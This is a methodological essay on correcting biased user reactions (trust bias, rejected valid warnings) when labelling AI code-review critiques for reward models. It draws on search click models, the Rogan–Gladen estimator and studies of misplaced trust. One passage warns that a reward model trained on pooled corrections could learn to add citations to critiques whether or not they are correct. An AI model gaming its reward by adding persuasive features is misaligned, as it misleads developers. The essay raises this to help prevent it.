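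The main difficulty in borrowing methods from search is separating a critique's wording and format from its substance. Search engineers can change a result's title without changing the page, so they usually treat presentation as separate from relevance. Even in search the separation is imperfect, since a website's name may be real evidence of how reliable the page is. A critique has no separate page, and its wording is part of its claim. For example, if a program crashes only on rare inputs, "This may crash" is true but "This will crash" is false.

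A severity badge is also a claim about how serious the fault is. A one-click fix implies that the proposed code is right, which can be false even when the fault is real. Zhong and colleagues found that more than half of the AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt were incorrect or replaced by another fix. The log should therefore have separate verdicts for the fault and the fix. Randomized comparisons still work for critiques, but someone has to check that all the versions make the same claim.

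### Which features to adjust for

To decide whether to adjust for a feature of a critique, the team can imagine changing only that feature. Whether the correct label would then change depends on what the label is meant to measure. The team should adjust for the feature if the correct label would stay the same, and keep the feature's effect in the label if it would change.

| Target | Adjust for | Leave in |
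|---|---|---|
| Valid | Emphasis, padding, one-click fixes and neighboring critiques; explanations, with separate estimates for valid and invalid critiques | Wording that changes the claim, such as "may" instead of "will" |
| Useful now | Emphasis; contrast with weaker neighbors | Clear explanations, correct fixes, accurate severity badges, time lost to padding |
| User agrees, on a matter of taste | Emphasis; effort saved by a one-click fix | Explanations of what the user is choosing between |
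| User changed something | Nothing | Every feature, because an edit counts whatever prompted it |

The last row is another reason not to use edits as the main target, since an assistant trained on them would be rewarded for anything that prompts an edit.

Applying the rule still takes judgment, and Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. One team might see a severity badge as decoration, while another sees it as part of the critique. Writing the target precisely settles some of these disputes. The badge is part of the critique if the target covers how serious the fault is, but it is decoration if the target covers only whether the fault exists.

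Expert verdicts can help with other features. The team can randomly give half its experts one version of a critique and half the other, and ask them all to apply the written target. If their verdicts differ consistently across many critiques, either the feature carries substance or it has swayed the experts too, and their reasons may show which. When the experts can't settle this, the team can follow Arena's practice and calculate the labels with and without the adjustment. It can then ask experts to check the critiques whose labels change most.

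## Correcting for misplaced trust and for valid critiques rejected

Some readers accept invalid critiques, often because they trust the tool, and some reject valid ones. Search engine researchers have a correction for both mistakes, but it requires information that reactions alone can't provide.

### Adding two error rates to the equation

Eye-tracking research separated trust from attention by showing that search users who had looked at two results equally likely to be relevant still clicked more often on the higher one. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) turned this finding into a click model with two rates. For critiques, these are the true acceptance rate, ε+, which is the probability that a reader accepts a valid critique, and the false acceptance rate, ε−, which is the probability that a reader accepts an invalid one.

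A critique is valid with probability γ, so someone who reads it accepts it with probability ε+γ + ε−(1 − γ). Multiplying by the exposure gives

P(accept) = θ(ε+γ + ε−(1 − γ))

Collecting the terms that contain γ makes this a straight line:

P(accept) = αγ + β, where α = θ(ε+ − ε−) and β = θε−

Here β is the acceptance rate of a class of critiques that are all invalid, and α is how much the rate rises if they are all valid instead. If readers make no mistakes, ε+ is 1, ε− is 0, and the equation reduces to θγ.

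Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive from May 2018. The false acceptance rate was much higher at the top of the list than further down, and it fell most steeply in Drive. The true acceptance rate, ε+, hardly changed with rank. The researchers concluded that users seldom miss a relevant document they have examined. But they had scaled all the rates so that ε+ equaled 1 at the top rank, so their estimates show only that ε+ is steady across ranks, not how high it is.

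### Why no weight can remove the false acceptances

Suppose a team multiplies every acceptance in some placement by a weight w. The average is then w(αγ + β), which should equal γ for every value of γ. For a class with no valid critiques, γ is 0 and the average is wβ. This is zero only if w is zero, which discards the data, or if β is zero, which means nobody accepts an invalid critique.

For example, inline critiques with θ = 0.9, ε+ = 0.8 and ε− = 0.3 have α = 0.45 and β = 0.27. If 20% of them are valid, developers accept 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.27 = 36%. A weight of 0.56 would turn 36% into the correct 20%. But the same weight would give 15% for a class with no valid critiques and 30% for one in which 60% are valid.

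Agarwal and colleagues proposed a weight of this kind. They multiply each click's exposure weight by ε+/(ε+ + ε−), the probability that a clicked result is relevant if half of all results are. In the example, this gives 29% instead of 20%. The method still raised the share of Gmail searches that led to a click by 0.33% compared with ordinary exposure weights, in a live test with about 100 million searches in each group.

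### Subtracting before rescaling

Vardasbi and colleagues solved the straight-line equation for γ instead. With A equal to 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise, their estimator is

(A − β) / α

Its expected value is (αγ + β − β) / α = γ, so it is unbiased. They call it an affine correction because it shifts each reaction as well as rescaling it. The table compares it with exposure weighting for two placements where 20% of the critiques are valid.

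| | Inline | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (θ) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| True acceptance rate (ε+) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False acceptance rate (ε−) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| α | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| β | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Acceptance in the log | 36% | 7.2% |
| Validity from weighting alone | 40% | 24% |
| Validity from the affine correction | (0.36 − 0.27) / 0.45 = 20% | (0.072 − 0.03) / 0.21 = 20% |

Weighting alone overstates validity in both placements, and by more where readers are more trusting. It can also rank classes in the wrong order. If 40% of the collapsed critiques were valid, developers would accept 11.4% of them, and weighting would estimate their validity at 38%. The estimate for inline critiques would still be slightly higher, at 40%, although they are valid only half as often.

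As with exposure weighting, the labels are right only on average. An accepted inline critique gets the label (1 − 0.27) / 0.45 = 1.62, and one that nobody accepted gets −0.27 / 0.45 = −0.6. Over 100 inline critiques, 36 acceptances add 58.4 and the other 64 subtract 38.4, so the labels sum to 20, the correct number of valid critiques. The negative labels cancel the acceptances that invalid critiques receive in the same placement.

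The labels can replace A/θ in the training loss. Training can then diverge toward predictions of 0 as well as 1, because an unaccepted inline critique has a weight of −0.6 on "valid". Squared error avoids this, as it did for the exposure weights.

If α and β are known exactly, 1,000 critiques give a typical error of 3.4 percentage points for inline critiques and 3.9 for collapsed ones. In simulations by Vardasbi and colleagues, rankings trained with the affine correction came closer to the best possible ranking than those trained with earlier methods.

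### The same formula in medical testing

Epidemiologists have used a version of this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for imperfect medical tests. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a disease in someone who has it. Its specificity is the probability that it comes back negative for someone who doesn't. If we think of a reader as a test for validity, the sensitivity is ε+ and the specificity is 1 − ε−. When everybody reads the critique, θ is 1 and the affine correction becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

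γ = (P(accept) − ε−) / (ε+ − ε−)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was correctly negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is (0.053 − 0.031) / (0.941 − 0.031) = 2.4%.

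The standard error, 3.7 points, is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study had only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. A team that corrects thousands of reactions with a handful of expert verdicts would have the same problem.

The formula also works only if the two acceptance rates differ. If readers accept valid and invalid critiques equally often, the denominator is zero and their reactions contain no information about validity. Statisticians call the difference between the rates Youden's J. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J, so halving J doubles the standard error. Researchers now use the same correction when a language model grades other models' answers, which is why the warning appears in that paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*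 (2026) derives the correction for that purpose.

### Different validity, identical reactions

Everything so far has taken α and β as known. The log can't reveal them. Choose any positive number a and any number b, and make three replacements:

- γ becomes (γ − b) / a
- α becomes aα
- β becomes β + αb

The predicted acceptance rate is then aα × (γ − b) / a + β + αb. The a's cancel, as do the two αb terms, leaving αγ + β as before. No amount of acceptance data can therefore distinguish the original values from the replacements.

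Suppose the tool writes performance warnings and crash warnings and randomly shows each kind inline or collapsed. Developers accept 36% of the performance warnings and 54% of the crash warnings when they are inline, and 7.2% and 15.6% when they are collapsed. All three rows of the next table reproduce these four rates, even with exposure fixed at 0.9 and 0.3.

| Performance warnings valid | Crash warnings valid | ε+ and ε− inline | ε+ and ε− collapsed |
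|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.10 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.64 and 0.24 | 0.58 and 0.02 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.52 and 0.24 |

Swapping critiques between placements makes a and b the same in every placement, but it doesn't determine their values. With perfect readers, swaps left only the overall scale unknown, but reader error leaves the zero point unknown as well. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that random swaps can't estimate their model's error rates, and used an iterative method on ordinary clicks instead. Such a method will settle on some values, but they depend on its starting point or on its assumptions about how relevance relates to a document's features.

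Crash warnings are valid more often than performance warnings in every row, so the reactions are still enough to rank the two kinds. (The order could reverse only if readers accepted invalid critiques more often than valid ones.)

An AI reviewer also has to decide whether to raise a critique, which depends on the share of critiques that are valid. Suppose a valid warning saves the developer an hour and an invalid one wastes 20 minutes. Warnings are then worth posting if more than 25% are valid. At 20% validity, each performance warning wastes an average of 4 minutes of developer time, while at 40% it saves an average of 12, even though the user reactions are the same in both cases.

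### Setting the level with gold labels

Gold labels, which are verdicts from careful expert checks or tests, can settle the question if they cover two classes that differ in validity. Suppose experts check a random sample of each kind of warning and find that 20% of the performance warnings and 60% of the crash warnings are valid. The two classes then give two points on the straight line for inline critiques:

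α = (0.54 − 0.36) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.45

β = 0.36 − 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.27

The same verdicts give α = 0.21 and β = 0.03 for the collapsed placement, with no extra work by the experts. One class wouldn't be enough, since many lines pass through a single point.

The classes should differ widely in validity. With 200 verdicts on each, the 40-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so α is accurate to within about 11%. If the classes were valid 55% and 60% of the time, the standard error would be about as large as the difference, and the estimate of α would be very imprecise.

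This calculation assumes that readers make the same mistakes with both kinds of warning. A team can avoid the assumption by having experts judge critiques that users have already seen. The share of valid critiques that users accepted estimates θε+, and the share of invalid critiques that they accepted estimates θε−, or β. Subtracting the second from the first gives α. Experts have to check unaccepted critiques too, because otherwise the team can't count the valid ones that users passed over.

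The developer replies that Lin and colleagues sorted can't serve as gold labels here, because they record the judgments whose error rates the team wants to measure.

The sample that experts label needn't contain valid and invalid critiques in their natural proportions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of positive cases in the gold sample from 30% to 70%, and the average bias of the corrected estimates stayed below 0.7 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labels between positive and negative cases to make the final confidence interval as short as possible. A team doesn't know beforehand which critiques are valid, but it can draw more from the classes where it expects to find the rarer kind.

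Once a team has gold labels, it is also questionable whether the method is worth using at all. Suppose experts check 200 of the inline critiques in the example. Their verdicts alone estimate validity with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the team instead uses them to estimate α and β and then corrects a very large log of reactions, the standard error is about 7 points. For the class that the experts sampled, the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the reactions.

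The correction is worth making only if the error rates also hold for critiques that no expert has checked, such as new kinds of warning or next month's reviews. Researchers often have to assume that they do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. It measured the model's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews and assumed that the same rates held for pairs written entirely by people, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

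### How often people accept wrong advice

Experimenters can measure the false acceptance rate by planting errors. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) did this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference from the results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

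The main comparison involved 129 students. A random half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. They accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, a gap of 16 points. The other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision, and they accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones. Almost a third of the students who only had to click accepted all eight suggestions, taking a median of 53 seconds.

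Tao and colleagues warn against treating these acceptance rates as typical, since half the suggestions were bad by design. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, and it shows that a small change to the interface can greatly alter the error rates. Suppose a team measured the rates on students who only clicked and then used them to correct the responses of students who gave reasons. The second group accepted about 63.5% of all the suggestions, so the corrected share of sound suggestions would be (0.635 − 0.65) / (0.81 − 0.65) = −9%, when the true share was 50%.

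Experts also sometimes trust AI when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. As with critiques, the most informative cases are those where the AI contradicted the person's earlier work. Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their correct answer 35% of the time when the AI was wrong.

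These average rates varied widely for the same physicians using the same tool, depending on how convincing the advice looked. When physicians thought that at least one passage supported the AI's answer, they adopted 77% of its corrections but abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). When they thought no passage supported it, they adopted 34% of its corrections and abandoned a correct answer in 2 of 25 cases (8%). The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the apparent support at random, so physicians may sometimes have rated a passage as supportive because they already found the answer persuasive.

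Expertise reduces misplaced trust but doesn't eliminate it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms and gave them a deliberately wrong AI suggestion in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

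Which reaction is used as the label also matters. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos, where some of the ratings contained planted errors. When asked whether they agreed, they flagged 44% of the errors and only 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about equally often after seeing correct AI ratings (17%) and wrong ones (21%), so a log of revisions alone would have hidden most of what they noticed.

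People can also be too skeptical. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this error in its title. A critique is a kind of accusation, so ε+ may rise when a tool sounds confident.

### How often doctors dismiss good warnings

Hospitals have studied the rejection of valid critiques for years. Prescribing software warns doctors about high doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings, leaving the prescription unchanged. In a chart review, clinicians later read the patient's records to decide whether the override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. This share also varied within one type of warning, for example from 44%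 to 89% for doses and from 27% to 88% for patients with kidney problems.

So if a team labeled every overridden warning as wrong, its labels might nearly all be right in one hospital and mostly wrong in another. These shares also can't be used in the correction, because they estimate how often a rejected warning was invalid, while the formula requires how often doctors follow valid warnings and how often they follow invalid ones. Estimating those rates requires a study that includes warnings doctors followed. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* is a careful review of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, with excellent agreement between its reviewers (kappa = 0.93), but all 300 warnings it sampled were overrides.

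Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, checked both kinds. They took 382 warnings from a Seoul hospital's emergency department. According to the computer log, doctors had overridden 200 and followed 182. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged that only 28 of the warnings were relevant to the patient. Doctors had followed 13 of those 28 (46%) and 8 of the 354 irrelevant ones (2%). They therefore rejected more than half of the valid warnings but accepted very few invalid ones, nearly the reverse of the students' behavior.

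The computer log had missed almost all of this. Warnings were relevant in 7.0% of the cases it recorded as overridden and 7.7% of those it recorded as followed, so a doctor's recorded reaction was nearly useless as evidence of whether the warning was valid. Doctors had often canceled a prescription after the warning and then issued the same one again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 warnings they had apparently followed were eventually overridden. Code review logs can be wrong in the same way if a developer changes a line and later changes it back.

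These figures are rough. With only 28 relevant warnings, the true value of the 46% rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 65%. The researchers chose warnings that doctors often override, and reviewers agreed only moderately about which were relevant (kappa = 0.47). The table shows the rates beside those from the two experiments.

| People and setting | Followed valid advice | Followed invalid advice | Gap |
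|---|---|---|---|
| Students, clicks only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Students, reasons required | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Physicians, when a source seemed to support the AI | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Physicians, when no source seemed to support it | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| Emergency doctors, prescription warnings | 46% | 2% | 44 points |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the doctors' rates include warnings they never read, while the physicians' rates cover only cases where they disagreed with the AI. But the rates differ so much that a team is unlikely to find error rates it can use in someone else's study.

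### Why one correction for all critiques misleads

In the click model, the error rates depend only on a result's rank. This keeps the number of unknowns small, and it may be reasonable for a list of ten search results that look similar. The assumption fails for critiques. Novices accept more wrong advice than experts. A fix that takes a week will lower ε+, because developers won't act on some valid critiques. Pride could lower it too, if developers defend code they worked hard on, although there is little direct evidence for this.

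Alert fatigue probably lowers both rates as well as exposure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, one developer recalled that early versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". In the accompanying survey, 45% of developers said they frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't interacted with.

Even when readers differ, a single correction using the average α and β can be right for every kind of critique. This holds if each kind goes to the same mix of novices and experts, because each kind then has the same averages. The correction fails when the mix differs, for instance if experts write harder code and so receive more critiques about concurrency.

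Differences between critiques are more dangerous, since a reward model takes the critique as input and can learn whatever feature misleads people. Suppose half of the inline critiques in the earlier example cite documentation and half don't. In each half, 20% of the critiques are valid, and readers accept 80% of the valid ones. But they accept 50% of the invalid critiques with a citation and 10% of those without one. The average false acceptance rate is still 30%, so the pooled values remain α = 0.45 and β = 0.27.

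| | With citation | Without citation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance in the log | 50.4% | 21.6% | 36% |
| Validity from the pooled correction | 52% | −12% | 20% |
| Validity from separate corrections | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The pooled correction gives exactly the right total, so checking the overall average would reveal no error. Yet in the corrected labels, critiques with citations appear far more likely to be valid than those without. An assistant trained on these labels would learn to add citations whether or not its critiques were correct. Chanda and colleagues' findings on physicians suggest that the effect in this example is plausible.

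### What separate corrections cost

Edwards and colleagues give the standard advice to estimate error rates separately for groups whose rates differ. Each group then needs its own gold labels, and the groups where readers are most easily misled need the most labels.

Suppose experts check 100 critiques with citations and 100 without. The corrected validity has a standard error of about 5 points for critiques without citations and about 18 points for those with citations, because their two acceptance rates are closer together. Reducing the 18 points to 5 would take about 1,300 gold labels. These figures assume a log so large that chance variation in the reactions doesn't matter.

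Two placements, three levels of experience, three sizes of fix and two formats make 36 groups, and even 100 labels in each would mean 3,600 expert checks. Smaller samples can produce impossible or inconclusive results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected an AI judge's verdicts separately for each product catalog. One catalog had only three gold labels that could be used to estimate specificity, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 gold labels for each of the two groups it compared, and the corrected difference was too uncertain to show which group was higher.

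A team therefore has to keep the number of groups small. It can start with one modest gold sample and compare how often readers accepted different kinds of invalid critiques. If the acceptance rate varies a lot with citations but little with the size of the fix, the team should split by citation and pool the rest. It should usually split by features of the critique before features of the reader, because the reward model can learn to exploit critique features.

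Widening the gap between the two acceptance rates can be cheaper than buying more labels. In the student experiment, requiring users to give reasons raised the gap from 16 to 45 points. Since the number of labels needed falls with the square of the gap, this increase would cut the number needed to roughly an eighth. But giving reasons takes users longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for eight decisions rose from about 2 minutes to 5. Few developers would tolerate that for every comment, but a team could ask for reasons on a small random sample. The error rates from that sample would apply only to reactions given with reasons, so the team would have to analyze the sample separately from the rest of the log.

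Where gold labels are too expensive, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates and discarding those that the data rule out. Readers accepted 56% of the critiques with citations (50.4% divided by the exposure of 0.9). A false acceptance rate above 56% would make the estimated validity negative, so it can be ruled out. If the team is confident that ε+ is 0.8 and that ε− is between 0.3 and 0.5, then between 20% and 52% of these critiques are valid. With the same costs as before, performance warnings in that range might or might not be worth posting, so this class should get the next batch of expert checks.

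## Using the reasons people give when they disagree

The corrections so far treat each reaction as a vote for or against a critique. Unlike a skipped search result, a rebuttal also gives a reason that someone can check. The reply to CodeRabbit, for example, was that the server decides whether there is another page of results.

Checking a user's reason for disagreeing can determine the correct label for a single critique, whereas the earlier corrections produce labels that are right only on average. But checking takes work, and many reasons don't dispute the critique at all, so it helps to sort them first.

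### Five kinds of reason

| Reason | Example | Validity label | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The loop stops because the server reports the last page | 0 if the claim checks out | The evidence |
| Missing context | The calling function already handles this error | 0 if the context is real and removes the fault | The context, as part of the training example |
| Deliberate choice | This is a prototype, so it has no error handling yet | Usually 1 | Useful now: no |
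| Preference | The longer version is readable enough | None | User agrees: no |
| Bare denial | "Wrong." | Estimated from similar denials | The user read the critique |

A user who reports a factual error may be mistaken, as the Google developers were about the placeholder warning. The label should stay undecided until somebody tests the claim.

Missing context is a common source of bad critiques. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 32% of developers said that AI comments can be wrong because the AI lacks unwritten project knowledge, and 28% said they can be wrong because it lacks code or documentation from outside the pull request. If the missing context refutes the critique, the training example has to include that context along with the label. Otherwise, a reward model could receive the same function and critique with the label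 1 from one project and 0 from another, and it couldn't learn why the labels differ.

A developer who defends a deliberate choice usually concedes the fault, so the critique is valid but not useful now. Some of these replies, though, supply context that the critique was missing. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the developer would want the fix if it took no effort. The prototype developer probably would, but a developer whose function is supposed to modify a list would not, because the behavior the critique describes is not a fault.

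A reply that a study classes as reporting an invalid suggestion can still concede the fault. In one exchange that Lin and colleagues reproduce, CodeRabbit pointed out that a package kept the urllib3 library at an old version, and the developer replied that the project already had an open issue about urllib3. The study counts the suggestion as redundant and therefore invalid, but for a validity label, the reply is evidence that the critique was right.

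A user's preferences are weak evidence of whether a critique is valid, and they may not apply to anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model judge whether complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It judged that 47.9% should, and a person who reviewed 165 of its judgments marked 86% as correct. The other complaints can still help the assistant serve the people who made them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that keep an explicit memory for each user. That memory would be a better place than a shared reward model to store a user's taste in test layouts.

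A denial without a reason can still help, even though it contains nothing to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good chatbot answers and asked two models to improve them with different amounts of feedback.

| Feedback | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
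| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Every answer contained an error, so every denial was true. The table therefore measures how much a true complaint helps, but not how often complaints are true.

The scheme for sorting replies needs options for "no reason given" and "unclear". GPT-5.1 had neither when it sorted the CodeRabbit rejections, because its instructions required it to choose exactly one of five reasons. A developer who wrote only "wrong" would probably have been counted as reporting a false positive. The scheme should also allow several reasons per reply, since a developer can say both that a warning is mistaken and that the code is about to be deleted.

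### Three reactions instead of two

Sorting every reply and checking its claims takes a lot of work, so most labels will still have to come from the type of reaction. The click model treats every reaction other than acceptance as the same outcome, so separating dismissals from rebuttals makes better use of the log.

Suppose 60% of critiques are valid. Readers accept, dismiss and rebut valid critiques with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For invalid critiques, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If people read 1,000 critiques, the log will look like this on average:

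| Reaction | Valid critiques | Invalid critiques | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 420 | 80 | 84% |
| Dismiss | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Rebut | 60 | 160 | 27% |

A yes/no model would combine the last two rows and give all 500 refused critiques a validity of 36%, which is too low for the dismissed critiques and too high for the rebutted ones.

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in terms of odds:

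odds after the reaction = odds before × P(reaction | valid) / P(reaction | invalid)

The odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A rebuttal multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, giving 0.375, or a probability of 27%. The reading rate cancels out if it is the same for valid and invalid critiques, because nobody can rebut a critique without reading it.

A second group might also receive critiques that are 60% valid, but rebut valid ones with probability 0.3 and invalid ones with probability 0.2. These might be senior developers who explain their deliberate shortcuts at length and close false alarms without comment. A rebuttal from this group multiplies the odds that the critique is valid by 1.5, which raises the probability from 60% to 69%. A team that labeled this group's rebutted critiques as wrong would mislabel more than two thirds of them.

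If each group reads 1,000 critiques, the combined log contains 480 rebuttals, half of them to valid critiques. A single estimate would put the chance that a rebutted critique is valid at 50%, which is wrong for both groups, so each group needs its own estimate.

Such differences probably exist in practice, since core and peripheral developers tended to give different reasons in the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. The reasons also varied by tool, with developers calling the suggestion incorrect in 20.6% of the discussions about Codex's comments, compared with 14% for Copilot and 12.6% for Cursor.

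Like the two acceptance rates, the three reaction rates can't be determined from reactions alone. The first group's log would look the same if only 50% of critiques were valid and readers accepted 80% of the valid ones, dismissed 16% and rebutted 4%. A rebutted critique would then have a 9% chance of being valid instead of 27%.

Gold labels resolve this, and a team needs only a few to tell the groups apart. If experts check 50 random rebuttals from each group, each estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the true values are 42 points apart. To reuse the result elsewhere, the team also needs experts to check accepted and dismissed critiques, so that it can estimate the reaction rates. If the share of valid critiques fell to 30% and the first group kept the same reaction rates, the share of its rebutted critiques that are valid would fall from 27% to about 10%.

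Sorting rebuttals by reason can remove some of the difference between groups. If senior developers who rebut valid critiques are mostly defending deliberate choices, their claims of factual error may be as reliable as anyone else's. A team with few gold labels should split rebuttals by reason first, and by group only if the groups still differ.

### Does this feedback improve a model?

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from people's complaints. The evidence comes from chatbots, where complaints usually appear in the user's next message.

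In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They found more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They decided against relying on praise, partly because some users praised the chatbot for answering harmful requests.

For their main experiment, they collected conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the user's message before the complaint. In one version it also saw the original answer and the complaint, and in the other it saw only that message. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. The table shows the models' scores after training on answers written without and with the complaint.

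| Conversations and model | MTBench, without → with | WildBench, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions, and hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

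Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback works and the usual way of measuring its value is flawed. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that should apply to all users, and had models revise the answers with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

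Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare pairs of revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision written with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's. Otherwise it mostly chose the revision that still had the problem. Revisions written without feedback changed style more often, and the researchers conclude that the judge was biased toward such changes.

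Liu and colleagues also relied on models to score answers, and one of their results supports this explanation. On the LMSYS conversations, their reward model gave the answer written with the complaint the higher score only 19% of the time when its input was just the original question, and 48% of the time when the input also included the complaint.

However, the resolution rates also come from a judge model, though this one saw the complaint and decided whether the revision had dealt with it. When people checked 65 of these verdicts on real conversations, agreement was weak (kappa = 0.24), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Kappa can be low because nearly all cases fall into one category, but the size of the improvement on real conversations remains uncertain. The test also assumes that the complaint was justified. If a user wrongly insisted on a different date for a battle, an answer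 that adopted the wrong date could count as a success.

The two sets of results are compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised particular answers without training a model, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on revised answers helps with new questions. Liu and colleagues also kept complaints that reflected one person's wishes. A model trained on such data might learn to make recipes vegan when nobody asked, which would fit their explanation for the WildBench scores. Anyone training on rebuttals should therefore remove the purely personal ones and measure success by whether particular faults were found or fixed, since a judge's overall preference can fail to reflect this.

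### Deciding who is right

Once the preferences and deliberate choices have been set aside, the remaining rebuttals dispute a fact. The team can settle many of these disputes with a fixed procedure:

1. **Extract the claims.** Write the critique and the rebuttal as one plain sentence each, without the tone, the severity badge or the names. In the CodeRabbit example, these are "The code keeps requesting pages forever" and "The code stops when the server reports the last page."
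2. **Find an observation that would separate them.** If the server has three pages, the code should stop after three requests or keep going.
3. **Make the cheapest check that could settle it.** This may be a test run on the version of the code that the assistant reviewed, the documentation for the right version of a library, or an expert who doesn't know which claim came from the user.
4. **Record the verdict and the evidence.** The possible verdicts are "critique valid", "critique invalid" and "undecided".

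Extracting the claims sometimes shows that both sides are partly right. For example, the code might stop after the last page but load all three pages at once when the user needs only one. The original critique would then be invalid as written, and the narrower fault would need its own label.

A test can also give the wrong answer if its author misunderstands what the code is for. A passing test is weak evidence against a critique about a rare failure, such as one that occurs when two users save a file at the same moment. A failing test is stronger evidence for the critique, as long as the team intended the behavior the test checks for.

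Some disputes have to stay undecided because the code no longer runs, the documentation is vague or the experts disagree. Developers are sometimes unsure themselves. Lin and colleagues quote a reply from one who was still "checking this with backend team". Any verdict at that point would be a guess, and the team can update the label if the answer arrives later.

Dropping the undecided cases from the training data can introduce a new bias. Of the 220 critiques that users rebutted in the first group, 60 were valid and 160 were invalid. Suppose tests settle 90% of the disputes over invalid critiques but only half of those over valid ones, because the valid ones involve rarer failures. The settled cases then contain 30 valid critiques and 144 invalid ones, so only 17% appear valid, when the true share is 27%. Among the 46 undecided cases, 30 critiques (65%) are valid. Counting the undecided cases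 as wins for the user would lower the estimate further, to 14%.

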